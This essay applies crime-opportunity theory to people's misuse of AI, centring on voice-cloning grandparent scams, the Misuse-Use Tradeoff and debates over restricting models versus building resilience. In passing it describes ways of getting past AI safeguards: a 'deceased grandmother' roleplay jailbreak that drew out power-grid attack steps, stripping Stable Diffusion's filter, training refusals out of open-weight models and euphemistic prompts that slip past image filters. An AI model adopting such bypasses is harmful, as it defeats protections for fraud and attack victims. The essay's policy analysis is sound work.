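# Reducing AI-enabled misuse by changing opportunities rather than capabilities

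## How crime-opportunity theory describes AI misuse

AI misuse is a person's intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, criminals clone a relative's voice to defraud a pensioner, or make sexual images of a real person without consent. The person is the offender and the AI system is a tool. This distinguishes misuse from accidents and from harm an AI system might cause on its own.

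Governments and companies can reduce AI misuse in two broad ways. A capability restriction limits what an AI model can do, what it will answer, or who may use it. An opportunity measure acts on any other condition the offence needs, such as bank accounts, phone lines, laboratory materials or web hosting. Criminologists have argued over a closely related choice since the 1970s. Most looked for the causes of crime in upbringing, poverty or psychology. A smaller group looked at the moment of the crime and argued that crime falls when the setting makes it harder, riskier or less rewarding, whatever the offender's character. *Crime as Opportunity*, a 1976 British Home Office study, set out the group's case. These ideas are now called crime-opportunity theory, and Johnson (2024), in *Identifying and preventing future forms of crimes using situational crime prevention*, extends them to online fraud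 and crimes involving AI.

Nobody knows how common AI misuse is. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026) notes that no country collects standard data on it, and most of what researchers know comes from court cases and news reports. The FBI first counted AI-related scams in its report for 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the totals as 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million* reports 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds that year and $20.877 billion in losses, so AI-related scams made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The true shares could be higher, since a victim may never learn that a voice was synthetic, or lower, since some victims will suspect AI where there was none.

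### Offenders, targets and guardians

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in 1979 to explain why crime rates in the United States had changed so much since the 1940s. Under the theory, a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same time and place. A guardian is anyone whose presence discourages the crime, more often a neighbour or co-worker than a police officer.

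Under crime-opportunity theory, crime can rise without any increase in the number of criminals. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) attribute the growth of burglary in the 1960s and 1970s to electronic goods becoming light enough to carry off and to more homes standing empty during the day as women took paid jobs. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

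AI changes all three conditions. Dzuba (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in social engineering*, a review of scams that work by deceiving people, argues that AI lowers the skill an offender needs and automates the search for people who are easy to fool. It also weakens guardianship, because AI-written messages get past spam filters and lack the clumsy grammar that users have learned to distrust. Dzuba asks whether an AI system could count as the motivated offender, but in misuse a person supplies the intent.

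In 2000, Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley proposed a further condition, that the offender must have the resources to commit the crime at the moment it becomes possible. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* adopts this condition. A thief who finds an open strongbox needs little more than a bag, whereas a safe-breaker needs tools and skill. An AI model belongs among these resources.

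### How offenders choose

Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke supplied the theory's account of decision-making, which criminologists call the rational choice perspective. It holds that offenders act for a purpose, such as money, excitement or revenge, and take some notice of effort, risk and reward. But they decide in a hurry, with poor information, and give more weight to immediate circumstances than to a prison sentence years away.

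Because offenders have different purposes, Cornish and Clarke insist on analysing one narrow type of crime at a time. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration, while a thief who sells parts may prefer an older model. The same holds for AI misuse. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and a gang that clones voices for fraud might use tools from the same company, but they differ in motive, skill, and how hard they will try after a setback.

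Let B be the reward an offender expects and C the perceived burden, including effort and risk. The offender goes ahead when B − C is above zero. Friction is extra time, expense, skill or exposure that makes a step harder without making it impossible. Adding friction of size f deters offenders for whom B − C was between zero and f. Most opportunistic offenders, who offend when it is easy, fall in that range, while committed offenders, who will invest effort to find another way, mostly lie above it. The effect of a given friction therefore depends on how many would-be offenders were in that range, which has to be determined from evidence.

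### Situational crime prevention and its five levers

Situational crime prevention applies the theory to reduce a specific crime by changing its immediate setting so that the crime takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. Clarke's formal definition, quoted in *Situational measures and mechanisms*, covers measures that target "highly specific forms of crime" and change the setting in a systematic and lasting way. It defines difficulty and risk as offenders perceive them. In three South Wales villages, burglary fell after a heavily publicised campaign to mark household property. Local offenders believed their risk had risen, although it had not.

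Cornish and Clarke sorted the 25 available techniques under five headings: increase the effort, increase the risks, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. A voice-cloning service can increase the effort of misuse by requiring the speaker to read a sentence of consent aloud before it copies the voice. Requiring identification from the person who collects the proceeds of an AI-assisted fraud increases the risk. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives identity checks on money transfers as its online example of increasing risk. A bank that holds an unusual payment for a day reduces the reward, because the victim may discover the fake voice and cancel.

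Provocations are cues that prompt people to offend, including the example of others. A social network that quickly takes down a fake sexual image of a pupil removes a prompt for classmates to make their own. An image-editing app could remove an excuse by warning users, when they upload a photograph of someone else, that making a sexual image of a real person without consent is an offence in their country. Criminologists disagree about whether provocations and excuses fit the rational choice account, since shame and anger may influence people without their weighing the consequences. For profit-seeking fraud, changing the effort, risk and reward matters more.

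### A voice-cloning fraud, step by step

A crime script is the ordered list of steps an offender must complete, from preparing for the crime to benefiting from it. Cornish introduced the idea in 1994 with the example of joyriding, which runs from gathering tools to driving out of the car park. Each step can fail. For example, the thief may forget a tool, the driver may return, or the gates may have closed.

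The "grandparent scam" can be analysed the same way, because prosecutors have described it in detail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (2026) covers call centres in the Dominican Republic that took more than $5 million from over 400 Americans, whose average age was 84. An "opener" rang the victim and pretended to be a grandchild who had been in an accident. A "closer" then rang as the grandchild's lawyer, asked for money and told the victim to hand a package of cash to a rideshare driver. The driver, who did not know what was in the package, took it to a "runner" nearby. Launderers moved the money to the Dominican Republic. The callers often rang again with a new story and asked for more money, sometimes two or three more times.

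Prosecutors in Vermont describe a similar operation in Montreal. The IRS's *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025) puts its takings at more than $21 million between 2021 and 2024. According to the indictment, callers told many victims that a court had issued a gag order forbidding them to discuss the arrest with anyone. In the terms of routine activity theory, the lie removed guardians, such as a daughter or neighbour who might have recognised the fraud at once.

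Neither account mentions AI, which makes the two cases a useful baseline. The table adds voice cloning to the steps that prosecutors describe.

| Step | What the offender does | Does AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a victim | Obtains names, phone numbers and family details of older people | Yes, by searching and sorting personal data |
| 2. Get a voice sample | Copies a recording of the grandchild from social media | Hardly; the step exists only because of voice cloning |
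| 3. Prepare the voice and the story | Clones the voice and writes the lines | Yes, this is its main contribution |
| 4. Arrange the calls | Sets up phone lines and callers who speak the victim's language | Partly, if software replaces some of the callers |
| 5. Make the opening call | Plays the distressed grandchild | Yes |
| 6. Make the closing call | Plays the lawyer, names a sum, demands secrecy | A little; the victim has never heard the lawyer's voice |
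| 7. Get the victim to the money | Has the victim withdraw cash from a bank | No |
| 8. Collect | Sends a driver, a courier or a fake bail bondsman | No |
| 9. Launder | Puts the cash through business accounts or a money transmitter | A little, with forged identity documents |
| 10. Withdraw | Takes out the money abroad and pays the staff | No |

Several of these steps take the offender very little effort. NBC Boston reported that the Montreal callers worked from spreadsheets of information about potential victims, so even finding a target had become routine. *AI-powered scams*, a public warning from the City of Roseville, California, says that a few seconds of audio from a social media post is enough to clone a voice. *The AI Scam Boom*, from the security company F-Secure, reports that scammers use voice cloning but that there is limited evidence of AI placing the calls. Better voice systems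 may have changed that since, and if AI takes over the calls, offenders will need far fewer English-speaking staff.

AI helps most in the first half of the script. If a capability restriction stopped every attempt to clone a voice, offenders could go back to human actors and the old script, which worked well enough to take millions of dollars. The restriction would prevent only the extra fraud that results when cloning makes calls more convincing or cheaper. Nobody has measured how much extra fraud that is.

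The second half depends on people, cars and bank accounts, and some of its steps come close to being choke points, which are steps in a crime script that many offenders depend on and few providers supply. Laundering is a better candidate than the runners' work, since a gang can recruit more runners. In the Dominican case, one launderer gave the operators access to accounts in the names of supposed businesses, and a second call centre shared the first one's runners. In its earlier announcement of the charges, *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that one runner had just delivered $189,250 to a single money transmitter in New York. There are also few banks and rideshare companies, and unlike launderers they have a reason to cooperate with the police. Whether controls at these points reduce fraud is a separate empirical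 question.

### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

The usual objection to all opportunity measures is that offenders will do something else. Displacement occurs when blocked offenders switch to another place, time, target, method or offence, or when new offenders replace them. Suppose banks in Massachusetts begin to question older customers who withdraw large sums. The callers could turn to victims in another state (place) or ring just before the branch closes, when staff are in a hurry (time). They could pretend to be students and ring the parents (target), ask for cryptocurrency instead of cash (method), or switch from fake family emergencies to romance fraud (offence). If the police arrest the callers, another gang may take over their spreadsheets (offender).

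The objection reflects a disagreement about what causes crime. Clarke wrote that if opportunity causes crime, reducing opportunity should reduce crime, but if opportunity only determines when and where crime happens, reducing it should only move crime around. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, an early paper on the subject, traces the belief that displacement is inevitable to theories that placed the causes of crime in the offender's disposition.

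Felson and Clarke argue that offenders displace only when the benefits of doing so outweigh the costs. In the notation above, an offender whom friction has stopped moves to a new route only if B′ − C′ − s is above zero. B′ and C′ are the reward and the cost on the new route, and s is the switching cost, meaning the money, time and skill needed to get there.

People who are blocked from one method of crime may not switch to another if it is harder, as fake coins on the London Underground show. Passengers had been wrapping 10p coins in foil so that ticket machines would accept them as 50p, and at the peak the machines took nearly 95,000 of these a month. After the Underground modified the machines, fake £1 coins appeared, and officials thought the problem had moved. But making a fake £1 coin required copper pipe, solder and some metalworking skill. The number never reached 3,500 a month, and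 the coins turned up at stations that the 50p fakes had not affected, so different people were probably making them.

Online, s may be very small. Ife and colleagues describe relocating an internet-based criminal operation as effectively "free" compared with relocating one in the physical world. For example, when a blacklist blocks a spammer's server, the spammer changes its address. The fraud script, however, has both online and physical steps. An offender who loses access to one voice-cloning tool can probably find another the same day, while finding a new launderer who will not steal the money or talk to the police should take much longer. Reviews of mostly physical crime have usually found displacement to be partial, but that may not hold for the online steps.

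Displacement can also make matters worse when offenders shift to more serious offences or more vulnerable victims, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre, calls "malign" displacement. Adaptation is slower, with offenders learning over months or years to defeat the measure itself, as car thieves did with steering locks.

Diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement, is a fall in crime beyond the places, targets or methods a measure covered. Offenders may overestimate how far the measure reaches, or they may conclude that the crime is no longer worth the effort. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* calls these processes deterrence and discouragement, respectively. For instance, if one voice-cloning company began reporting fraudsters to the police, some fraudsters might avoid its competitors too. The net effect of a measure is its direct effect, plus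 diffusion, minus displacement.

### API access and open-weight models

How easily an offender can switch between AI models depends largely on how developers release them. A model offered through an application programming interface (API) stays on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can refuse a request, record it, or close the user's account. Providers also build in safeguards (training, filtering or monitoring) meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

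Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but a user with some skill can train the refusals away. The developer does not see users' requests, has no accounts to close and cannot recall the copies. Maras describes a related case, Xanthorox, a criminal AI tool whose developer purportedly hosts it on private servers, which makes it harder to trace and take down. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, notes in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* that companies now produce models small enough to run on a smartphone and publish some of them openly.

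Step 3 of the fraud script could be a choke point if only a handful of companies offered good voice cloning, all through an API. It stops being one once a good enough open-weight model is in circulation. How good the model must be depends on the offence. The capability gap, or how far the best open-weight models trail the best API models, may matter a great deal to someone attempting a difficult cyberattack, but it matters much less to a fraudster whose cloned voice has to convince a frightened grandparent for two minutes over the phone.

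### Where the line between the two approaches blurs

Criminologists would treat restricting a capability as a kind of situational crime prevention applied to the tool, not as something sharply distinct from reducing an opportunity. The fifth of Cornish and Clarke's 25 techniques is to control tools and weapons, and their examples are "smart" guns, disabling stolen mobile phones, and limiting spray paint sales to juveniles. A voice model that refuses to imitate a named person without consent fits this technique well.

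Ekblom and Tilley make a different distinction, between measures that change what an offender chooses to do and measures that change what an offender is able to do. Locking up ladders so that burglars cannot borrow them is a measure of the second kind. This distinction is separate from the one between model and setting, because changes to either can take away an ability. For example, a model can refuse to clone a voice, and a bank can freeze a launderer's account.

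An identity check on an API account is both a capability restriction and an opportunity measure. It restricts capability by limiting who may use the model. It also attaches a real name to every request, which raises an offender's risk of being caught, as an identity check at a money-transfer counter does.

The two terms are still worth keeping because Clarke's definition calls for measures against specific crimes, and a general-purpose model is not specific to any. Restricting the model affects every offence it could assist and every honest user, whereas a bank's questions to an 84-year-old who is withdrawing $12,000 in cash affect only a few types of fraud and a few customers. That breadth can be an advantage or a drawback, depending on the offence.

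In practice, preventing misuse means choosing which step of the crime to act on. The AI Security Institute begins its work on criminal misuse by identifying the stages where AI could most help an offender succeed. In the grandparent scam, those stages are imitating the grandchild's voice and making the opening call. After the victim agrees to pay, the money still has to pass through a bank teller, a driver and a launderer, and a cloned voice doesn't help the offender with any of them.

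## The theoretical case for and against restricting AI capabilities

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose a method for choosing which step of a misuse to act on. They defend capability restrictions, but only under certain conditions.

### The Misuse Chain

Anderljung and Hazell break a misuse into a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. An offender acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse harms someone, and society responds. Governments and companies can therefore modify capabilities beforehand, mitigate the harm while it spreads, or respond afterwards. For example, a social network can mitigate harm by slowing the spread of a fake image. Responses include punishing the offender and changing who bears the loss. In the United States, cardholders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives card companies a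 reason to invest in security. Officials can also change the procedure that was open to abuse. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and officials took them seriously until the student admitted it. The federal government's website for public comments now has tests to keep out automated submissions.

"Capability" in this taxonomy covers the AI model, the chips, data and research needed to build it, and whatever else the offender needs. Someone who has designed a toxin still has to make it, and someone who has written propaganda posts still needs accounts that look authentic. Anderljung and Hazell count limits on materials and accounts as limits on non-AI capabilities, but criminologists would call them opportunity measures because they don't change the AI model. Some of the "capability" interventions that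 Anderljung and Hazell recommend therefore work by reducing opportunities.

Measures on the model itself are capability restrictions in the narrower sense. A developer can remove harmful material from the training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. It can also filter requests and outputs, or bar particular users. Most of these measures work only if people use the model through an API. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

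### Weighing misuse against use

Nearly every measure against misuse also hinders honest use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

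The "effect" is the fraction of the harm, or of the value, that the measure removes. (In their prose, the two authors define the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, with use on top, so that a better-aimed measure would score lower. The formula has it the right way round.)

The product equals the total harm the measure prevents divided by the total value it destroys, so a product above 1 favours acting. The harm prevented is the number of misuses, times the harm of each, times the share caught, times the fraction of harm removed. A product of 3 means that the measure prevents three times as much harm as the value it destroys.

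Suppose an image model has a million legitimate uses and 1,000 misuses, or 1 misuse per 1,000 legitimate uses. If each legitimate use is worth 1 unit and each misuse does 200 units of harm, the Value Ratio is 1/1,000 × 200 = 0.2, so misuse does a fifth as much harm as legitimate use does good. Withdrawing the model would stop all legitimate uses and all misuses, so its Targetedness Ratio would be 1 and the product of the two ratios would be 0.2. On these numbers, withdrawing the model would do more harm than good.

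Now suppose the developer adds a filter that catches 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses. It halves the harm of the misuses it catches, perhaps because the offender ends up with a less convincing picture, and completely blocks the legitimate uses it catches. The Targetedness Ratio is 80/2 × 0.5/1 = 20, and the product is 0.2 × 20 = 4. The filter prevents 80,000 units of harm and eliminates 20,000 units of value.

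The result depends heavily on how common misuse is. With 1 misuse per 10,000 uses, the same filter scores 0.4, meaning it does more harm than good. Anderljung and Hazell list estimating the tradeoff empirically as future research. The filter's accuracy matters as much. They cite a 2023 OpenAI classifier that recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text. A misuse filter that had those rates and blocked everything it flagged would score above 1 only if the total harm from misuse were at least 35% of the total benefit from legitimate use.

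### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts a misuse as prevented once the model refuses it, but the offender may go to another model. If half of the prevented misuse moves elsewhere and does the same harm there, the filter in the example prevents 40,000 units instead of 80,000, and the result falls from 4 to 2. If a fraction d of the prevented harm is displaced in this way, the result is multiplied by (1 − d), so this filter stops being worthwhile when d exceeds 75%.

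Honest users can switch as well, which reduces the harm the filter does to them. If half of them also found an equally good model, the result would return to 4. Offenders seem likely to switch more often, because someone planning a fraud has a stronger reason to keep looking than someone whose harmless request for a picture has failed. The result would rise if a refusal persuaded some offenders to give up on AI tools generally, which would be a diffusion of benefits. The formula also omits fixed costs, such as building the filter and reading users' requests to check it, although Anderljung and Hazell mention money and privacy as costs.

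The same correction applies to opportunity measures, since a bank that questions large withdrawals also displaces some fraud to other banks. Comparing the two approaches therefore requires an estimate of d for each. Theory alone cannot provide these estimates, but it suggests looking at how hard it is to switch to an alternative at the blocked step. For an AI model, that depends largely on the capability gap and whether it is closing.

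### When a restriction is worth it

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene later in the Misuse Chain. They consider restricting a capability a blunt tool because it happens long before the harm, when less is known about what the user intends. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to secure it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against AI-enabled phishing must be outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. An offender can use AI to scan social media profiles, pick targets and write persuasive emails. None of these tasks is malicious by itself. The criminal plan exists only in the code that joins them together, which the model never sees. This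 is a good argument about phishing, but it is weaker for requests whose content reveals the purpose, such as a request for a sexual image of a named classmate.

Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that make a capability restriction more likely to be warranted.

- **Other measures fall short.** Defending against a nuclear weapon is very hard and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to limit who can get one.
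- **The harm is large.** It may be large compared with the benefits, as with DeepNude, an app for removing the clothes from photographs of people. It may also be large in absolute terms, even if the benefits are larger still.
- **The restriction is well targeted.** A provider can look at a customer's pattern of requests over time instead of judging each one alone. It can also add an invisible watermark to images, which costs honest users almost nothing and helps platforms to recognise fakes later.

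Anderljung and Hazell apply the conditions to three cases, one of which involves MegaSyn, an AI system for finding new drugs. In 2021 two researchers reversed its setting so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell favour putting such systems behind an API with a toxicity limit, a log of outputs and an approval process for legitimate researchers, because defending a population against chemical weapons is so difficult. But they think non-AI measures, such as screening orders at chemical synthesis companies, probably matter even more.

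They suspect that the most effective measures against phishing may be those that stop the message from doing harm. For fake images, they expect simple prompt filters to miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. A user can get a violent picture by asking for a horse lying in red liquid, while a filter might reject a request for a swimmer doing the breast stroke. They prefer watermarks and detection. So even a paper written to defend capability restrictions relies heavily on opportunity measures.

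### The case for adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm that follows from a given spread of a given AI capability. The paper borrows the idea from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Its argument has three premises.

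The first premise is that capability restrictions become less feasible as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing than GPT-3. To keep a fixed level of capability out of circulation, a government must supervise more and smaller developers each year, perhaps eventually including private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues allow that rules for the most advanced models at any given time may remain workable. Their premise therefore counts most against restrictions meant to prevent offences that need only modest AI.

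They also argue that safeguards can fail. Some developers release models without them, and users can strip them from open-weight models. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. Users can also trick an API model into answering, which is known as jailbreaking. Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, jailbroke a version of ChatGPT in May 2024. It refused to explain how to hijack a power grid, but began to outline the steps when they asked it to play a deceased grandmother telling a bedtime story. They acknowledge that developers may have closed such loopholes since. Safeguards do fail, but this is a weaker argument against them than it seems, because opportunity measures fail too and a safeguard that a committed offender defeats may still stop an opportunistic one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept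 that training models to refuse creates friction for casual offenders.

The remaining premise is that restrictions block good uses. Removing knowledge of virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists who study disease. Adaptation measures can also block or burden good uses, so the two approaches differ in degree here. For example, requiring identification from everyone who opens a social media account would burden millions of honest people to stop a few propaganda campaigns.

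Together, the premises support adding opportunity measures to capability restrictions, which is all that Bernardi and colleagues propose. They sort adaptation measures by when they act. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from leading to harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. If a gang sent phishing emails to a company's staff to steal its secrets, the company could keep staff contact details private (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers (remedy). Punishment counts as avoidance because the threat of it deters people before they offend.

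The table applies both schemes to a voice-cloning fraud.

| Measure | Stage for Anderljung and Hazell | Type for Bernardi and colleagues | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voice model will not copy a voice without consent | Modify capabilities (AI) | Capability-modifying | Capability restriction |
| A phone company demands proof of identity before it provides lines | Modify capabilities (non-AI) | Avoidance | Opportunity measure |
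| A bank teller questions the withdrawal | Mitigate harm | Defence | Opportunity measure |
| Police seize the money from a launderer and return it | Respond | Remedy | Opportunity measure |

Some remedies help victims without deterring offenders. If a bank reimburses a fraud victim from its own funds, the fraudster's reward is unchanged. If police recover the money from the launderer, the reward disappears. Crime-opportunity theory therefore predicts that recovery will reduce fraud, but that reimbursement will do so only if its cost pushes banks to tighten their checks.

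Opportunity measures have the further advantage that they can also make attempts without AI less likely to succeed. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates API safeguards, which make the provider's controls harder to evade, from measures in society, which lower either the harm of a successful attempt or the chance of success. For example, a teller's questions also protect customers from callers who use human actors.

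### Rare and catastrophic misuse

Situational crime prevention was developed for crimes such as burglary, car theft and vandalism, which have many offenders, most of them opportunistic. A measure that stops half of them is a success, but that would be too low a standard for attacks with engineered viruses. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner lays out the steps behind this worry and accepts most of them: advanced AI could make hugely destructive attacks much easier, enough people would attempt them, society cannot reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions.

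Catastrophic attacks are a hard case for opportunity measures. Suppose, for illustration, that plotters make 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and halving the success rate of each attempt lowers it only to about 40%. Halving the success rate of voice fraud would be a large improvement, but few people would accept a 40% chance of catastrophe. Friction would also deter few of these plotters, because someone prepared to commit mass murder expects a reward, in revenge or ideology, that outweighs ordinary inconvenience.

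In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attack with a biological weapon takes many steps beyond getting information. The plotter also needs materials, access to specialised equipment and practical know-how from laboratory work, and the attack might be stopped at any of these points. They suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to beat the controls.

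The reply is persuasive because the chances of completing each step multiply. Suppose a plot has six steps and the plotter has a 70% chance at each. The chance of completing all six is about 12%. If AI makes one step certain, the total rises to 17%. If screening then halves the chance at another step, the total falls to about 8%, below the original 12%. Even a committed plotter may fail for lack of an ingredient.

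However, this calculation assumes one try at each step. A plotter who can make five attempts at the screened step, each with a 35% chance of success, has an 88% chance of getting through. Screening is therefore far more effective if a refused order leads to a report to the police, or at least to other suppliers, than if the customer can order elsewhere. The same is true of refusals by an AI model, which only delay a user who can open a new account after each one.

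AI may also remove steps from a crime. Criminals without technical skill can already buy hacking tools and services, but Fiorinelli and Zucca point out that this trade still depends on groups, whereas generative AI could let one person do the work alone. A plotter who replaces accomplices with software has fewer people who could talk to the police. The case for changing opportunities instead of restricting capabilities is also stronger for some catastrophes than for others. A biological or chemical attack requires laboratory work, while an attack on a power grid might be carried out almost entirely online, where offenders can retry easily and change tools quickly.

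Criminologists studied how to stop committed offenders before AI. In *Outsmarting the terrorists*, Clarke and Newman (2006) criticise governments for fighting terrorism the way they fight crime, after the fact. They want governments to reduce terrorists' opportunities by protecting vulnerable targets and controlling tools and weapons. They also want security forces to plan as attackers do, by picking out targets, studying their weaknesses, and working out which weapons an attack needs and how an attacker would get close. The book analyses suicide bombings step by step, much as a crime script would, and draws lessons from airliner hijacking. It also asks how a country that cannot keep guns from ordinary criminals could keep weapons from terrorists, a task Clarke and Newman think is manageable. Their programme includes controlling tools, so it gives no reason to leave a dangerous AI model unrestricted.

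### Resilience or non-proliferation

Toner rejects the conclusion that strict non-proliferation, meaning preventing the spread of dangerous models, is the only way to manage catastrophic misuse. She finds this conclusion stated unusually clearly in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. To keep malicious people away from AI that could do catastrophic harm, they propose tracking advanced chips, securing model weights against theft, and building safeguards into models.

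She objects that although the cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. Governments can hope to keep track of the few companies that can afford to train the best model, but a terrorist needs only one that is good enough. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Non-proliferation would grow more intrusive and less effective every year.

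She proposes instead that governments treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". In that time, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and help power grid operators repair their systems. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability because they lengthen the buffer. She admits that the plan could fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive at once.

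Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions will gain a few months at most, and they call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on a single choke point. Their view is compatible with situational crime prevention, which looks for choke points, since a choke point is useful only while offenders have no way around it. An API model stops being a choke point once someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. A control on laboratory materials may last longer because reagents, unlike model weights, can't be downloaded.

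*AI as Normal Technology* adds that restrictions can weaken defenders. Programs that find software flaws automatically have been freely available for years, and software companies have used them to fix their own products. If AI developers train models to be useless for finding flaws, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, defenders lose a tool while determined attackers build their own. This argument holds only if defenders act on what they find. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that attackers briefly gained the advantage in the internet's early years.

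It is uncertain whether governments would carry out a resilience programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are much less so. Existing rules also leave gaps. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from providers that screen their orders. That rule does not bind privately funded terrorists, so it will hinder them only if the remaining providers screen too.

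Kapoor and Narayanan accept that governments have done little so far to build resilience. Restricting models requires action against a few companies, which a president can attempt alone. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which they do not think the US federal government does well. They still prefer resilience, because a country that relied mainly on restrictions would be very vulnerable if someone found a much cheaper way to train a model.

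## Reviews of whether blocked crime moves elsewhere

Criminologists have measured displacement for decades, mostly for burglary, robbery, drug dealing and other crimes at physical places. Their reviews contain far more evidence about offenders moving to other streets than about offenders switching tools.

### Displacement and diffusion in 102 evaluations

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) started from more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which includes better locks, alarms, cameras and street closures. Of these, 102 allowed some check for displacement or diffusion. They yielded 574 observations because some evaluators checked several offences or several neighbouring areas. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, according to the Center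 for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. This standard is loose, because a rise in burglary on the next street is consistent with displacement even if burglary there was already rising.

Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of observations and of diffusion of benefits in 27%. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the counts by type. They add up to 572, while the published total is 574.

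| What changed | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The Center concludes that diffusion is at least as likely as displacement. In the table, this holds for places but not for offences, targets, methods or times. Across the 300 observations of those four types, displacement appeared 84 times (28%) and diffusion 52 times (17%). Only 49 observations concerned methods, and even if all were independent, sampling error alone would leave the true rate anywhere between about 13% and 36%.

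How much of the gain displacement cancels matters more than how often displacement occurs. Only 13 of the 102 evaluations had enough data for Guerette and Bowers to compare the size of displacement with the gain, and only for crime that moved from one place to another. In those 13, displacement tended to be smaller than the fall in crime where the measure applied, so on average the measures still prevented crime.

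### The weighted displacement quotient

Guerette and Bowers made that comparison with the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson had introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003). An evaluator counts crimes before and after a measure in three areas: the treated area (A), a nearby area to which offenders would most plausibly move (B), and a control area that shows the general trend in crime (C). Ratcliffe and Breen, in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, give the formula, written here with 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it:

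WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by the control area's count removes changes that affected the whole city. The first bracket is positive if crime in the nearby area rose relative to the control area, and the second is negative if the measure worked.

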